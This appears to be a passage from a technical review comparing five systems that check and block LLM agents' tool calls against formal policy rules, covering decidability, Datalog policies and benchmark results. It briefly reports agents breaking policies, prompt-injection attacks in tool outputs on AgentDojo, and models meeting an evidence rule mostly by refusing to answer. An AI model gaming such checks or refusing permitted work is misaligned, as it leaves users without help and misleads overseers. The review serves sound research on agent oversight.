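| AgentLTL | `∀x ∈ D. (¬refund(x) U close(x)) ∨ G ¬refund(x)` | "For every x" in front |
| MENTOR | `¬refund(x) W close(x)` | An unwritten "for every x" in front |
| Winston and colleagues | `(assert (=> refund_allowed ticket_closed))` | None |
| FORGE | `Deny(a) :- Refunds(a, x), not ClosedBefore(a, x).` | An unwritten "for every a and x", with "there is an earlier event" inside `ClosedBefore` |

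In Agent-C, the quantifiers range over steps instead of tickets. The translation of rule 3 is

∀t (tool(t) = refund → ∃t′ (t′ < t ∧ tool(t′) = close ∧ ticket(t′) = ticket(t)))

Each step holds exactly one call, so a session is a data word if calls have a single argument. The formula has two step variables and no "directly before", so it belongs to the NEXPTIME-complete fragment of two-variable logic. Rule 2 compares two call arguments, so it needs the small-domain argument instead. The full language is undecidable because conditions may multiply whole numbers. A single rule can require a call whose arguments solve a given polynomial equation, and no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a whole-number solution.

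MENTOR's rules are universal. One of them, from a travel manual, forbids booking a train or a flight from x to y before checking the distance from x to y:

¬(booked_train(x, y) ∨ booked_flight(x, y)) W checked_distance(x, y)

The operator W ("weak until") also allows the distance check never to happen, as long as no booking happens either. The rule has two free variables under a temporal operator, so it isn't monodic, but a domain of two cities is enough to check whether a booking is possible. Separate quantifier-free constraints restrict argument values. For example, a business-class booking needs an urgent reason.

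AgentLTL's version of rule 3 is universal and monodic. In the table, D is the set of tickets in the session, and refund(x) abbreviates `CalledWith(refund, {ticket: x})`. The paper's argument-binding rule has the same form as rule 1 and requires every file name, identifier or number in the final answer to occur in some tool output. But AgentLTL also allows nested quantifiers, which take the language outside the decidable fragments. The formula F r(x, y) can serve as a two-place relation between values, so rules can express arbitrary first-order sentences about a finite set of values. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every such rule set whether it is satisfiable.

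In the system of Winston and colleagues, a language model reads the conversation and fills in variables such as `ticket_closed`, rather than the formula binding the argument. If the model mistakes one ticket for another, the solver can approve a refund that breaks the rule, even though it evaluates the formula correctly. The solver checks only a single call, as in Cedar.

FORGE needs three more Datalog rules to define `ClosedBefore`:

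```
Before(a, e) :- DependsOn(a, e).
Before(a, e) :- DependsOn(a, d), Before(d, e).
ClosedBefore(a, x) :- Before(a, e), Closes(e, x).
```

The left side of a rule holds if everything on the right does, and a variable that occurs only on the right is existentially quantified. `DependsOn` comes from a graph that FORGE builds during the session, in which an event depends on the messages and tool results that may have influenced it. If a single agent's model reads its whole history before each call, every call depends on everything before it, so dependence matches the order in time. With several agents, some events are unordered, so the methods for traces don't carry over directly. The graph is useful here because an approval given to one agent needn't count for another.

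### Deciding on the next call

The systems treat the future differently, as the double-charge trap shows. One rule requires a refund, but refunds are forbidden once the ticket is closed. Suppose the record already contains a double charge on ticket t7 and the agent now tries to close t7.

Agent-C would reject the call because no continuation of the session could then obey all the rules. It checks this by adding the proposed call to the session and running the solver Z3. If the model's weights are public, Agent-C can discard just the faulty part of the call and let the model continue from there. Otherwise it requests a whole new call. Each query has a two-minute limit, and Agent-C also rejects the call if Z3 returns no answer in that time, so rules that are hard for Z3 to check can block compliant calls.

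If the agent closes t7 first and then calls a tool to record the double charge, the test would make Agent-C block the call, because recording the charge would create a duty that no continuation can meet. The agent would remain compliant even though the customer would get no refund.

MENTOR treats the session as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. Each position in the game represents the requirements that the rest of the session must meet. A program marks the tools that break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and the tools that help fulfil an open duty. With the double charge on record, MENTOR would block the call to close t7 as unsafe and suggest the refund as progress. The game also accounts for possible later tool results, such as one that reveals a double charge the agent must then refund. Agent-C, by contrast, requires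 only one compliant continuation, and its solver may choose whichever results of future calls make that continuation compliant.

AgentLTL would let the agent close t7, because it blocks a call only if the session so far definitively violates a rule. It checks rules about what must eventually happen after the session ends, so the missing refund would show up in the final score. FORGE and the checker by Winston and colleagues would also allow the call, unless someone had written a separate rule against closing tickets with an outstanding refund.

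### What Datalog changes

FORGE can always reach a decision on a call if the policy uses only plain Datalog rules. These rules never create new values, and a rule with k variables has at most nᵏ instances over n values. An evaluator that adds facts until nothing new follows will therefore finish, in polynomial time for a fixed policy. FORGE blocks the call if the facts include `Deny`, allows it if they include only `Allow`, and otherwise applies a default. Policies may also call external functions, and evaluation is then guaranteed to finish only if these functions can't keep feeding new values into recursive rules.

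Comparing two policies is harder. One Datalog program is contained in another if, on every set of facts, the second derives everything that the first does. Oded Shmueli proved in 1987 that no algorithm can decide this for recursive programs. A Datalog program can imitate a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building strings, by turning the grammar rule S → A B into

```
S(x, z) :- A(x, y), B(y, z).
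```

The program then derives S(x, z) whenever the labels along some path from x to z form a string of the grammar. One such program contains another exactly when its grammar produces every string that the other's grammar produces, and whether this holds is undecidable. So if an author replaces one recursive approval policy with another, no general procedure can confirm that the new one permits everything the old one did.

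Containment is still undecidable if policies can't use recursion but can use "not". Layers of rules with "not" can express ordinary first-order sentences, so Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies again. Banning both makes containment decidable, but a policy then can't follow a chain of influence of any length or deny a call because it lacks an approval.

### What the evaluations measured

All five papers test how agents behave under the rules. Several use τ-bench or its successor τ²-bench, in which an agent must follow a written policy while serving a simulated airline or shop customer. The table gives one result for each system.

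| System | Test | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | τ-bench retail, 115 tasks, Qwen3-32B | 37.7% of sessions compliant; 25.5% of tasks completed compliantly | 100%; 53.3% |
| AgentLTL | 12 synthetic workflows, Gemma-4-31B | Compliance score 0.789 | 0.961 |
| MENTOR | AgentOrca bank, 51 tasks, Qwen3 | All five runs succeed on 37% of tasks | 80% |
| Winston and colleagues | τ²-bench airline, 50 tasks, GPT-4.1 | About half of the calls that change data are invalid | 29% |
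| FORGE | τ²-bench airline, 50 tasks, average of three models | 74.7% of runs succeed | 81.5% |

Agent-C reached full compliance with every model, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, mostly because it is designed to block every call that breaks the encoded rules. The share of tasks completed is more informative, and it changed little for stronger models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 66.1% to 69.3%, according to the conference abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. On 34 adversarial tasks, where the customer wants something the policy forbids, Agent-C prevented all harm. Without enforcement, Claude caused harm in 29% of the retail cases.

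Enforcement can also make agents perform worse. Elkoussy and Perez found that blocking a call with a warning improved compliance for five of seven models but slightly lowered it for two strong ones. Ending a session after three violations of the same rule gave four models their worst scores. Winston and colleagues' checker blocked some correct calls as well as invalid ones. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, FORGE cut the rate of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), describes a case in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings.

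An experiment in AgentLTL shows the weakness of plain satisfiability in practice. Its rule requires everything an answer names to occur in a tool output, so an answer that names nothing obeys it. When Elkoussy and Perez told models to answer only from evidence or refuse, more answers obeyed the rule, but with the larger models most of the increase came from refusals. For Gemma-4-31B, answers that were both correct and supported rose from 0% to 3.4%, while incorrect answers that obeyed the rule rose from 1.6% to 9.7%.

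### What the papers check before deployment

MENTOR does the most before a session begins, because it builds and solves the game once for each manual. The manual's author could use the result to find faults. If no tool is safe at the start, the agent can't guarantee that it will comply with the rules, and if a tool is unsafe in every position the agent can reach, MENTOR will never allow it. But Anand and colleagues use the result to guide the agent and don't describe a fault report for the manual's author.

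The game also models only which tools the agent calls, not the constraints on their arguments. If those constraints ruled out every travel class, the agent could still finish the task in the game by booking a flight, and the conflict would appear only when Z3 blocked each attempt. MENTOR also tracks each route separately, so a game for one route can't reveal a conflict that arises only between two routes.

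Palumbo and colleagues come closest to proposing the checks that a rule author needs. They write that a program can search Datalog policies offline for contradictions between allow and deny rules, for redundant rules, and for the conditions under which a sensitive action would be blocked. They add that these analyses "are not always complete for fully recursive policies", which is expected because containment is undecidable for such policies. The paper's main text reports no results from these checks, and its case studies measure only enforcement.

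The main text of the Agent-C paper describes no check of the rules before deployment, but the system's run-time query could provide one. Running it with an empty session would test whether the rules are consistent, and adding `Exists(refund(ticket = x), True)` would test whether refunds are a dead action. Z3 might fail to decide either query, as it may at run time, because session length has no limit.

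For AgentLTL, "offline" means scoring a finished session. The benchmark's rule sets are consistent because a program first generates a correct session for each task and then derives the rules from it, so at least one session obeys them all. Companies that write rules by hand don't have this assurance, and Elkoussy and Perez say that they do not address "the failure modes of misspecified procedures".

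Winston and colleagues reviewed their rules by hand and used benchmark runs to find mistakes. One rule allowed cancellation within 24 hours of booking:

within_24h → cancel_allowed

This formula does not restrict later cancellations. If `within_24h` is false, the solver can still set `cancel_allowed` to true, and the call passes. A solver could have found the mistake without a benchmark run by testing whether `cancel_allowed` can be true when none of the policy's reasons for cancelling applies.

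Contradictory rules in this system would make every query unsatisfiable, so the checker would block every tool it guards. It would then send the agent a minimal set of conflicting formulas and a request to revise its plan, although only the rules' author could fix the problem. Checking the rules alone with a single query before deployment would reveal the contradiction.

### Rules drafted by language models

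Four of the papers have a language model draft formal rules from a written policy, which makes errors more likely to go unnoticed. MENTOR has the most elaborate process, in which one model translates the manual and another writes test sessions and labels each as compliant or not. A program the paper calls a "conflict checker" then reports where the rules and the labels disagree. It doesn't compare the rules with each other, but the tests can still rule out some conflicts. If the rules accept a test session that contains a refund, they are consistent and refunds aren't a dead action. If they reject every such session, refunds may be a dead action or the tests may be poorly chosen. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests doesn't prove the rules capture the manual correctly.

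None of the five papers gives a rate of contradictory rules among its main results. The figures they do give concern whether a translation matches its source:

- Winston and colleagues found that a model with a repair loop produced valid code of 50 to 60 lines that left out many essential rules. A specialised AWS tool produced about 600 lines and covered around 95% of the policy, as judged by a language model, but many rules were still too weak.
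- Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules for Agent-C. An agent using them did exactly as well as with handwritten rules, but the model tended to add checks that the rules for other tools already covered. An implication test could identify these.
- Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of machine translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning.

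These figures suggest that an author who finds a conflict should first compare the formal rules with the original policy. They don't show how often rules conflict, because a mistranslated rule set can still be consistent, and a faithful translation can contain a conflict that was already in the policy.

The survey by Dantas and colleagues, based on searches in May 2026, also covers systems outside this group of five, including AgentSpec, VeriGuard and AgentVerify. AgentSpec is the most important of these. Its rules consist of a trigger, a condition and a response, and both Agent-C and MENTOR use it as a baseline. Open-weight models complied in 82% of sessions under AgentSpec, compared with 38% without a guardrail.

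Dantas and colleagues define verification as determining whether an agent's plan satisfies a safety property. This definition does not cover comparing safety properties with each other.
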